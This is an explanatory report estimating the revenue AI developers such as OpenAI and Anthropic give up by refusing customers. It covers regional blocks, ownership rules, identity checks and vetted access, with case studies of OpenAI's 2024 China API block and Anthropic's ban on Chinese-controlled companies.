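# Revenue forgone from customer and regional access restrictions by AI developers

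## What does a developer lose when it refuses a customer?

Access restrictions are refusals by AI developers to sell a model, or a feature of one, to a whole class of customers, regardless of how those customers would use it. The developers that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Between them, they have turned away customers in China, companies with Chinese owners, users who would not prove their identity and, for their strongest models, most people they had not approved beforehand. Many of these customers were willing to pay. The lost revenue is hard to establish because companies' accounts don't record the sales they declined.

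Developers sell their models in three main ways. Individuals and offices pay a fixed monthly subscription for a chatbot or coding tool. Businesses connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pay for each token, a small unit of text, code or images that the model reads or writes. Businesses can also buy through the cloud channel, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells them a developer's model on their existing cloud account, bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The cloud channel brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Both reports draw on the prospectus that Anthropic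 published in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public, which is the source of most of the hard numbers about its business.

A developer refuses customers first through its contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to use the models only in line with a separate policy on supported countries and regions, which forms part of the contract. The policy excludes any place not on its list. It also binds the customer's users, so a firm in a supported country cannot build an app on Claude and offer it in an unsupported one. Anthropic may suspend an account that breaks the rule, and it may end any contract without cause on 30 days' notice.

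### Four kinds of restriction

Under a *regional block*, a developer offers no service in countries missing from its list of supported countries. Anthropic does not offer its products in mainland China or Hong Kong, and it recently cut off people travelling there as well, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Space Daily reported that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either.

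An *ownership rule* restricts access based on who controls the customer, regardless of where the customer operates. Anthropic adopted one in September 2025 that excludes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. It therefore excludes a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in a supported country, which a regional block would allow. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic argued that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they remain under this pressure when they operate abroad.

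*Identity verification* is a requirement to prove who one is, usually with a government-issued ID, before using a model or feature. It turns away otherwise eligible customers who cannot produce the document or would rather not. Anthropic's terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company acknowledges in its prospectus that verification varies by access channel. A check on Anthropic's own accounts therefore may not apply to a customer who buys through a cloud company.

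Under *vetted access*, a developer sells a model or capability only to customers it has approved, either individually or through a programme. Anthropic's prospectus describes "trusted access programs" as one of the company's means of blocking misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

The four restrictions leave different amounts of evidence for estimating lost revenue. When a developer applies an ownership rule to existing accounts, it can add up what those accounts used to pay. A regional block in place from the start leaves no past payments to count. If a user gives up at the ID form, the developer has at most a record of an unfinished sign-up. With vetted access, the developer may know who applied but not who decided against applying.

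### Who decides, and against whom

Developers sometimes refuse customers because of a government order. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and that Anthropic suspended them for all customers until the government relented. That lost revenue resulted from an order, whereas revenue lost to Anthropic's ownership rule results mostly from the company's own choice. The two are hard to separate fully because Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" together to justify its list of regions, and because it expects that Washington may one day forbid it to serve customers linked to China. If the law would soon have stopped a sale anyway, a developer that stops it early loses only the revenue from the months in between.

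A developer can refuse a customer because it fears the customer might harm third parties, or because the customer is a rival. The clearest competitive case is OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned the AI developer xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters that it completed the purchase in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. It could do so because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of control.

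In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI did not mention competition, but the market-research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

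Developers' terms of service commonly protect them against rivals. Anthropic's, for example, forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product or train a competing model. A worry that an AI competitor will break such terms is a worry about competition, even if the developer calls it compliance. That worry is legitimate, but it differs from wanting to keep a dangerous capability away from an attacker, so revenue lost because of it should not be counted as a cost of preventing misuse.

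OpenAI did not cut off Cursor in the end. It extended access past the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The tool, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the newer GPT-6 family, with stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms. The French site Clubic, in *OpenAI fait volte-face*, repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI did not want to lose such a popular outlet while trying to raise revenue before its own share offering, but adds that nothing confirms it. A withdrawn threat costs a developer little. At most, OpenAI lost three months of sales of its newer models through one tool.

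### Forgone revenue and its three corrections

*Forgone revenue* is what the developer would have earned without the restriction, minus what it earned with it. The second amount is in the developer's accounts, but the first can't be observed and has to be estimated. Treating everything the excluded customers used to spend, or would probably have spent, as the loss nearly always overstates it, for three reasons.

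Some excluded customers keep paying. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it complained that companies from restricted regions had continued to use its services through subsidiaries in other countries. Some users in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Continued use by excluded customers through subsidiaries, intermediaries or disguised accounts is called *circumvention*. Other workarounds are legitimate. If OpenAI had cut off Cursor, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models there with their own API keys, as IDC pointed out, and OpenAI would have billed them directly. In both cases, the developer loses less revenue than its list of banned customers suggests. A restriction that is widely circumvented costs the developer little revenue because it has little effect.

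The second correction is for scarce computing capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, a developer can sell someone else the computing time a refused customer would have used. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). In the extreme case, where other buyers are waiting to pay the same price, refusing a customer loses the developer no revenue.

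A developer may not fully replace the revenue from a customer it refuses. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as one pool for research, training and customers, and does not disclose how it divides it. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. Capacity freed by banning a customer may therefore go to a training run, which is useful to Anthropic but brings in no revenue that quarter. Computing shortages also end. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. If so, refused customers will become harder to replace.

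The third correction is for the difference between revenue and profit, because a developer that loses a sale also avoids the cost of serving it. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents, up from 2 cents. By these estimates, refusing a dollar of sales lost Anthropic almost no profit in early 2025 but much more in 2026.

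To see how the corrections combine, suppose a developer bans a group of customers who would have spent $200 million over the following year.

| Step (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending by excluded customers without the ban | $200m |
| Less the 30% that continues through other routes | −$60m |
| Revenue that really leaves | $140m |
| Less the half that the developer recovers by selling the freed capacity | −$70m |
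| Net loss of revenue | $70m |

The net loss is about a third of the headline figure. It equals S × (1 − c) × (1 − r), where S is spending without the ban, c is the share of that spending that continues despite the ban, and r is the share of the remainder that the developer recovers by reselling the freed capacity. The result depends heavily on r, which outsiders cannot see. If the developer had resold 90% of the freed capacity instead of half, the loss would be $14 million.

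At Anthropic's margins for the first half of 2026, the $70 million in lost revenue would mean $46 million to $60 million in lost profit, depending on whether partner fees and marketing count as costs. At the margins of a year earlier, the lost profit would have been $8 million at most. These margins are averages, so the profit lost by refusing a single customer may be higher or lower. Anthropic has also signed many computing contracts that it must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. If refusing a customer leaves chips idle because nobody else wants them, it saves no computing costs, and the lost profit approaches the full lost revenue.

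### Run rate is not revenue

Figures for lost revenue rarely come with a clear period, which is as serious a problem as the missing corrections. A *run rate* is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (The National Law Review, 2026). The result is a projection of a year's revenue if nothing changed. Booked revenue is what the company recognised in its accounts for a completed quarter or year.

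For a company that grows slowly the two come out much the same. Anthropic's are wildly different. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, puts its run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its booked revenue for that year was $4.59 billion. By late May 2026 the run rate had reached $47 billion, nearly three times the $16.29 billion that the company booked for the whole first half of the year. Set the invented $200 million against each measure in turn and it can look like almost anything:

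| Anthropic's revenue, by measure | Amount | $200m as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Booked, full year 2025 | $4.59bn | 4.4% |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9bn | 2.2% |
| Run rate, late May 2026 | $47bn | 0.4% |
| Booked, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56bn | 1.7% |
| Booked, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | 1.2% |

Several of these comparisons are meaningless. A year's lost sales should be compared with the same year's revenue, and a quarter's with the same quarter's. If the developer had imposed its ban on 1 September, and the customers had been spending evenly at $200 million a year, the ban would have reduced that calendar year's booked revenue by only about $67 million before any correction. If the customers' spending had been growing as fast as Anthropic's total revenue, their annual spending rate at the time of the ban would greatly understate what the developer gave up over the next twelve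 months. Anthropic has stated a cost for its own ban on Chinese-controlled companies, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of these measures it uses.

Accounting differences also complicate comparisons between companies. Patience explains that Anthropic books its cloud sales gross, meaning it counts everything the customer pays as revenue, including the cloud company's share, which it then enters as a cost. A developer that booked only what the cloud company passed on would report less revenue from the same sale and a smaller loss from refusing it.

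## What did OpenAI give up by blocking API traffic from China in 2024?

OpenAI never offered its models in China, but Chinese developers paid for them until July 2024. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI's list of supported countries left out mainland China and Hong Kong. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* describes how users there opened accounts through VPNs and obtained API keys, the codes that let software send requests to a model. For about a year, developers also reported that they could call the API from China without a VPN. Some of those calls failed, which made Lu suspect that OpenAI knew where they came from.

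OpenAI occasionally enforced its country list. In April 2023, some Chinese users reported losing their accounts, according to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). But The Batch's *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* notes that enforcement was generally light. An industry insider quoted in Securities Times' *OpenAI will terminate its services to China* said that calling the API from China had always carried the risk of a sudden block, which a hobbyist could accept more easily than a company. Well before 2024, cautious companies therefore had a reason to buy OpenAI's models some other way.

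Late on Monday 24 June 2024, OpenAI began emailing users in China to say that their organisations had "API traffic from a region that OpenAI does not currently support" and that it would take further measures against such traffic from 9 July, Baptista and Mo reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI firms woo OpenAI users as US company plans API restrictions*. A spokeswoman confirmed that OpenAI was taking "additional steps to block API traffic from regions where we do not support access", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). OpenAI gave no reason, though the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI days before. The block took effect on Tuesday 9 July, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

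Press reports disagreed about how many countries OpenAI supported. Securities Times counted 161, while Yicai Global gave 188. The South China Morning Post printed "over 160" in one article and "over 188" in another a few days later. The higher figure is probably right, because OpenAI's API list had 188 entries in June 2026. The 161 may come from an older version of the list. The difference hardly matters for the revenue question, since neither count included China, Hong Kong or Macau.

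### A filter on location

OpenAI blocked traffic based on where it came from, regardless of who owned the customer. Its warning email told users they could continue if they accessed the service in a supported region, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9*. A Beijing company whose software ran on a server in Singapore could therefore pass the filter, while an American company with a server in Hong Kong could not. OpenAI's rules also forbid offering access in an unsupported country, so a developer in a supported country could break them by serving users in China.

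In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who ran several projects, each with its own API key, wrote that the warning did not identify which key had caused it. Another user replied that OpenAI gave customers no log of individual calls or the IP addresses behind them.

The developer suspected an app that ran on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on machines around the world. A user in Hong Kong who opened the app would probably reach a nearby Cloudflare machine, which would then send the request to OpenAI. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support staff said that some of the app's traffic had come from China, Hong Kong and Macau before 2 June. The developer put the share at about 5%. The developer limited the app to supported countries but could not get OpenAI to confirm that the change had worked.

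So the block also cost OpenAI some revenue from developers who may have had no connection to China beyond a few users there. The filter could make mistakes too. For example, uiui123131 reported in *Cloud Run in asia-northeast3 Suddenly Getting 'unsupported_country_region_territory' Error from OpenAI API* (June 2025) that OpenAI was refusing requests from Google's data centres in Seoul, although South Korea is a supported country.

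The block changed little at first for developers in China who already sent their requests through another country, and OpenAI was still paid for the tokens they used. Developers using overseas servers reported no immediate impact, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's article. Developers told Lu that OpenAI had only made an old barrier official. Many of them already used a VPN or paid an aggregator, a company that passes on requests to many different models. Lu says using an aggregator was generally cheaper than buying a VPN and opening an OpenAI account.

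### Microsoft kept selling

Chinese companies could also legally buy the same models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the block, Microsoft published a guide on the Chinese messaging app WeChat with steps for moving from OpenAI's API to Azure. Two days later its Hong Kong office announced "no change to our Azure OpenAI service offerings in Hong Kong", according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*.

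In July, a Microsoft spokesperson also said that eligible customers in mainland China still had access through models running outside the country, and that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Three Azure customers in China confirmed that they could still use the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*.

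In the summer of 2024, customers in mainland China could get access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure fairly easily. Lu reports that they applied with their company's details or a work email address, and that some used the models to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms. Microsoft closed the service to individual developers on the mainland from 21 October 2024, citing regulatory requirements, but kept it open to companies, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributes the change to local rules, so it was not OpenAI's decision.

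When a customer moved to Azure, OpenAI lost most but not all of the revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that, under the agreement then in force, OpenAI received 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's services. The table below shows how much OpenAI received from each dollar a Chinese developer spent, assuming the developer paid the same price everywhere.

| Where the developer spent the dollar after the block | OpenAI's revenue |
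|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, through an overseas server, VPN or aggregator | about $1.00 |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | $0.20 |
| A Chinese company's model | $0 |

OpenAI's profit fell by less than this suggests, because Microsoft ran the models on its own machines. If OpenAI was keeping less than 20 cents of each dollar of API sales after the cost of serving them, it earned more from a customer who moved to Azure than from one who stayed. OpenAI's 2024 margin isn't public, but it could have been that low, since Anthropic was keeping only about 12 cents in early 2025, by the estimate given earlier.

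The number of customers that moved is harder to establish. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told employees that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. Azure's AI revenue there had risen 400% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024 and about tripled in the next, which began just over a week before the block.

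Taken literally, these rates mean that every $1 of revenue in the first year became $5 in the second and about $15 in the third. Revenue grew by much more in dollars after the block than before it, which is consistent with OpenAI's customers moving over. But the business was already growing fivefold a year before the block, so the figures can't show how much of the later growth came from displaced developers. They also cover other companies' models.

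### What the Chinese rivals offered

Nearly ten Chinese developers offered to take over OpenAI's customers within about a day of the news, according to Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Most promised help with moving and a stock of free tokens. Dong (2024), in *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers*, and The Guardian's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* between them give the main terms:

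| Company | Free tokens | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 150 million | Training courses for developers who switched |
| Tencent Cloud | 100 million | New users only, until the end of July |
| Baidu | 50 million, plus an amount matching the customer's use of OpenAI | Free migration |
| SenseTime | 50 million | Staff to help customers move |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million | Migration services |

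Zhipu's total consisted of 50 million tokens for GLM-4, which it presented as a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4, and 100 million for a cheaper model. Baidu's offer was the most useful to large customers because it grew with their previous use. But Dong points out that Baidu still charged for further training, prompt adjustment and custom development, and a company with a working product might need all of these. Alibaba also advertised a price for Qwen-plus well below GPT-4's.

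Investors expected some of these offers to work. Shares in iFlytek, which had made one, rose 7.8% on 26 June. Lu was less sure. She had heard few responses from customers, and developers on social media did not seem convinced that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's straight away. They had put up with VPNs, middlemen and unstable connections to use OpenAI's models, which suggests that they saw a large gap in quality. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that local models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but Lu could not tell how it got that number. Reports of the offers don't include the number of developers who accepted them.

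The offers also make OpenAI's loss harder to estimate. Chinese developers were in a price war before the block, as Dong notes, so some of OpenAI's customers would have left for cheaper models anyway. Their later spending doesn't count as revenue that OpenAI gave up in July 2024.

### How large could the loss have been?

OpenAI has not said publicly how much revenue it lost. In *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, Chen cites an industry insider who said, without giving an amount, that Chinese start-ups building apps on the API brought OpenAI revenue. OpenAI was private and published no accounts for 2024, so even the size of its API business that year is uncertain.

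Two figures give a rough idea of China's possible share of that business. The first is China's share of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress was about 1.5%. OpenAI's share might have been lower, because Microsoft sold openly in China, or higher, because Chinese demand for AI was growing unusually fast. The second is the 5% of traffic in the Cloudflare case. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single developer, known to us only because the app triggered a warning, and because traffic isn't the same as spending.

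The next table shows three cases, each assuming direct API sales of $1 billion a year. That total and the shares of customers who stayed, moved or left are round numbers, chosen for easy scaling. The 10% in the last column is deliberately generous.

| Illustrative assumptions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of API sales | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly spending from China before the block | $15m | $50m | $100m |
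| Share that continues through other routes | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share that moves to Azure | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Share that leaves for Chinese models | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Revenue lost by OpenAI | $5m | $27m | $100m |

In the middle case, OpenAI loses $27 million, which is all of the $15 million that goes to Chinese models plus 80% of the $15 million that moves to Azure. Across the three cases, the loss ranges from about 0.5% to 10% of API sales, whatever the size of the business. The range is wide because the estimate multiplies two unknowns, how much Chinese developers were spending and how many of them actually stopped paying OpenAI. Selling the freed computing capacity to other customers would reduce the loss in all three cases.

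Growth could raise these figures. If the displaced developers' spending had tripled over the next year, as Azure's AI revenue in China did, OpenAI would have been forgoing revenue at three times these rates by the summer of 2025. Small start-ups matter most because a few might have become large customers. The industry insider in Securities Times warned that start-ups without their own technology might fail if they did not find an alternative in time. If they failed, OpenAI would also lose whatever they would have spent later.

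All of these estimates compare the block with the light enforcement that came before it. A comparison with unrestricted sales in China would give a much larger number, but it would overstate the loss because the Chinese government kept OpenAI out of the mass market. The government blocks ChatGPT with its firewall, and in February 2023 regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group, two of the country's largest technology companies, not to offer ChatGPT services to the public. Even Microsoft, which wanted the business, had to turn away individual developers. It did sell to companies, and OpenAI could perhaps have done the same.

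### The policy since 2024

OpenAI's list of places where its API is supported still left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau in June 2026. OpenAI may block or suspend anyone who accesses its services from an unsupported place or offers them there. By September 2026 it was also warning on its help pages that it would block customers who used a payment method from outside its supported countries. This makes connecting through a foreign server less useful to a developer who has only a Chinese bank card.

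Chinese customers can still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, and the spending there is large. In June 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, largely to use OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times. In November it was close to a deal for about $500 million more, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. If ByteDance spent the whole $500 million on OpenAI's models and OpenAI still received its 20% share from 2024, OpenAI would get $100 million. The revenue-sharing terms may have changed since then, and the summary of the deal gives no period for the spending.

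ByteDance's contract is better evidence of Chinese demand than anything from 2024, but the remaining $400 million should not be counted as revenue that OpenAI gave up. Much of the Chinese companies' spending on Azure supports their expansion abroad, and a company of ByteDance's size could probably have bought through a foreign subsidiary if OpenAI had restricted access only by location. OpenAI also seems not to want all of this business. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's complaint to Microsoft that Chinese firms use its models for distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs. The complaint concerned Chinese firms in general, and the report does not accuse ByteDance.

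OpenAI may publish better numbers if it sells shares to the public. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, the company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator but had not decided when to go ahead. The draft was still confidential in early October, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that an offering is unlikely before 2027.

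## Whom does Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled companies exclude, and has it kept them out?

A Chinese group could get around OpenAI's 2024 block by using a server or office abroad. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic introduced an ownership rule, effective immediately, to try to close that route to its own models. Anthropic was the first major US AI company to make such a change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

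Anthropic's ban covers organisations whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not sell. Crossing the 50% ownership threshold is only one way to meet this test of control, so a company could be barred even if Chinese owners held less than half of its shares.

Anthropic named only China in the announcement, but the rule applies to every place missing from its list of supported countries. Those places include Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, according to Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين*.

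Suppose an engineer at a German company goes to work in Shanghai for a month. The regional block cuts her off while she is there, but her colleagues in Germany keep their access. If a Chinese group buys the company, the ownership rule cuts off all its staff, including those in Germany.

The ownership rule is also harder to apply. A developer can infer a customer's location, though imperfectly, from its internet traffic, but not its owners. Anthropic needs company records for that, and a subsidiary's name and address may not identify its parent. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership.

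### Hard cases

The companies in the table are invented. Each would pass a regional block as long as its staff worked in supported countries.

| Company | Chinese ownership | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary | A Chinese group owns all of it | Excluded |
| German manufacturer | A Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 55% of the manufacturer | Excluded if control passes from link to link; below the 50% line if the stakes are multiplied |
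| French software firm | One Chinese company owns 40% | Allowed, unless that shareholder controls the firm in some other way |
| British joint venture | A Chinese company owns exactly 50% | Not over the line, so the result depends on who controls it |
| American start-up | Three unrelated Chinese companies own 20% each | Excluded if their stakes count together |

Anthropic aimed the rule at Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that a growing number of these subsidiaries were used to get around controls on US technology, and named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

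The German manufacturer is harder to classify. The Chinese group can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the manufacturer's other shareholders, so the group controls the manufacturer. But if we multiply the stakes, the group owns 60% × 55% = 33% of the manufacturer, which is less than half.

The phrase "owned, directly or indirectly" could support either method. Tracing control fits the rest of the announcement better, because Anthropic said it was worried that Chinese law can force companies to cooperate with the state. A parent company passes that pressure to its subsidiaries through its voting power, whatever its share of their profits.

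When a single chain of ownership links a group to a firm, tracing control excludes every firm that multiplying the percentages does, because a product of percentages can exceed 50% only if every percentage in it does. With two chains, multiplying can exclude a firm that tracing control does not. Suppose a Chinese group owns 40% of a firm directly and 40% of a second company that owns another 40% of the firm. Multiplying gives 40% + 16% = 56%, which is over the 50% threshold. Tracing control gives 40%, because the group does not control the second company. Anthropic did not say which method it uses.

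The French firm shows why a shareholder register may not be enough. A 40% shareholder can control a company if the other shares are spread among many small owners, if its own shares carry extra votes, or if it has the right to appoint most of the directors. Anthropic's general wording seems to cover all three cases, but the announcement does not define control.

Anthropic's ban refers to ownership by "companies" in unsupported "regions". The plurals suggest that separate stakes count together, even if the owners are unconnected. On that reading, the ban would exclude an American start-up owned 30% by a Chinese company and 25% by a Russian one.

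### What the current terms settle

In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic had barred the staff of Russian companies from using Claude even abroad. The reports concerned a new version of Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy, which took effect on 12 November. According to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, Anthropic said on 8 October that the new version only clarified how existing restrictions apply. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* nevertheless calls the provision on corporate control the key change.

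Anthropic's account is more convincing. Its 2025 announcement already covered majority-owned companies wherever they operated, and Al-Manar reports that the Russian technology site Rozetked found the same provisions in the May 2026 version of the policy.

The policy answers some questions that the 2025 announcement left open. It covers organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, and foreign organisations under the direct or indirect majority control of people or companies from one, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). The 2025 announcement's 50% threshold counted only companies as owners, but the policy now clearly covers an American start-up that is 80% owned by an individual in Beijing. Al-Manar reports that the policy applies where owners from these regions have a controlling stake or otherwise exercise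 control, which keeps the French firm's position uncertain.

The policy also applies to Claude bought through cloud companies and authorised resellers. Nationality alone does not exclude anyone. The Geek explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. It is less clear how Anthropic would treat a Chinese citizen who has lived in London for twenty years and owns a business there. If nationality doesn't matter for users, it probably shouldn't matter for owners, but The Geek's example concerns an employee.

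Anthropic's commercial terms contain no ownership percentage and no method for tracing a chain of shareholders. They favor Anthropic in doubtful cases. It may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" the customer is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A customer who disagrees must first try to settle the dispute informally, and after 45 days either side can take it to binding arbitration.

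Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic could lose some customers that its rule doesn't exclude. A European company with a 45% Chinese shareholder may well be eligible, but it can't be sure, so building a product on Claude is riskier for it than for a competitor with no Chinese owners. If it chooses another supplier for that reason, Anthropic loses the revenue, but the company won't appear on any list of banned accounts.

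### What the Financial Times found in July 2026

Ten months after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter told the paper that Ant Financial, the Chinese financial technology group, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached them through an intranet connected to Ant's Singapore entity. This is the Singapore subsidiary case from the table, the easiest to decide under the rule, so unclear wording does not explain why the accounts stayed open.

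Five ByteDance employees told the paper that their company, by contrast, did not provide access to Claude but had begun in 2026 to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through VPNs. A personal subscription is a contract between Anthropic and the individual under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), so Anthropic sees a person and a payment but no company whose ownership it could check. An engineer who connects from mainland China also violates the older regional restriction, so the ownership rule adds little in such cases.

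최 reports in *中 앤트, 클로드 몰래 쓰다 딱 걸렸다...앤스로픽 "우회접속 철벽차단* that Chinese companies with Singapore entities could also buy access to Claude through Microsoft's Azure, and that their engineers on the mainland then used it over internal company networks. Microsoft replied that Anthropic monitors the use of its models and enforces its own terms, with Microsoft's support.

That reply shows a weakness in the rule. Anthropic's ban covered cloud customers from the start, according to The Decoder, but the cloud company signs them up and bills them. Microsoft is better placed than Anthropic to know who they are but has less reason to care, since it openly sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies in the first half of 2026, so this is a large gap.

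Smaller users rely on intermediaries that relay requests from China through Claude accounts registered elsewhere. 최 reports that large Chinese AI groups generally avoid these services because they fear that the operators will store their prompts or resell them to competitors. Similar businesses exist in Russia. Vedomosti reported that market participants in July 2026 valued platforms that give companies access to foreign AI models, including Claude, at about 3 billion roubles a year.

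None of the practices that the Financial Times described breaks US or Chinese law, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* notes. They breach Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic has to enforce the ban itself, with whatever help its cloud partners give.

China's rules on moving data across borders bar these companies from building consumer apps on foreign models hosted abroad, but the government does not regulate their use of such models for internal research and development, according to 최. So even without the ownership rule, Anthropic could not have sold Claude to power a chatbot for the Chinese public. On the mainland, it could sell mostly tools for staff, especially programmers, among whom Claude is popular.

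The findings rest on anonymous sources, but they are specific, and Anthropic did not dispute them in its reply. It restated its policy, said it works with partners to find and ban accounts, and called itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies" (PRC is the People's Republic of China), as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). It was also updating its detection tools as users found new ways around them. The evidence is enough to establish that large Chinese companies kept using Claude after September 2025, but not how much they spent.

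### Enforcement since July

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about one appeal in ten. The total covers violations of every kind, and one person can hold many accounts, so it doesn't show how many Chinese-controlled companies lost access.

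Some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts in November after an identity check involving a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs after the same check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Anthropic had published no total for these closures by 12 November.

At the same time, 袁 reports, Claude gained an interface in simplified and traditional characters. Customers could also pay through UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and choose China as their billing region. Some Chinese users took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted their money after all. Many people outside mainland China read Chinese and carry UnionPay cards, which could explain the first two changes, but not the billing region. In July, 최 had reported that Anthropic did not allow payment through Chinese banks.

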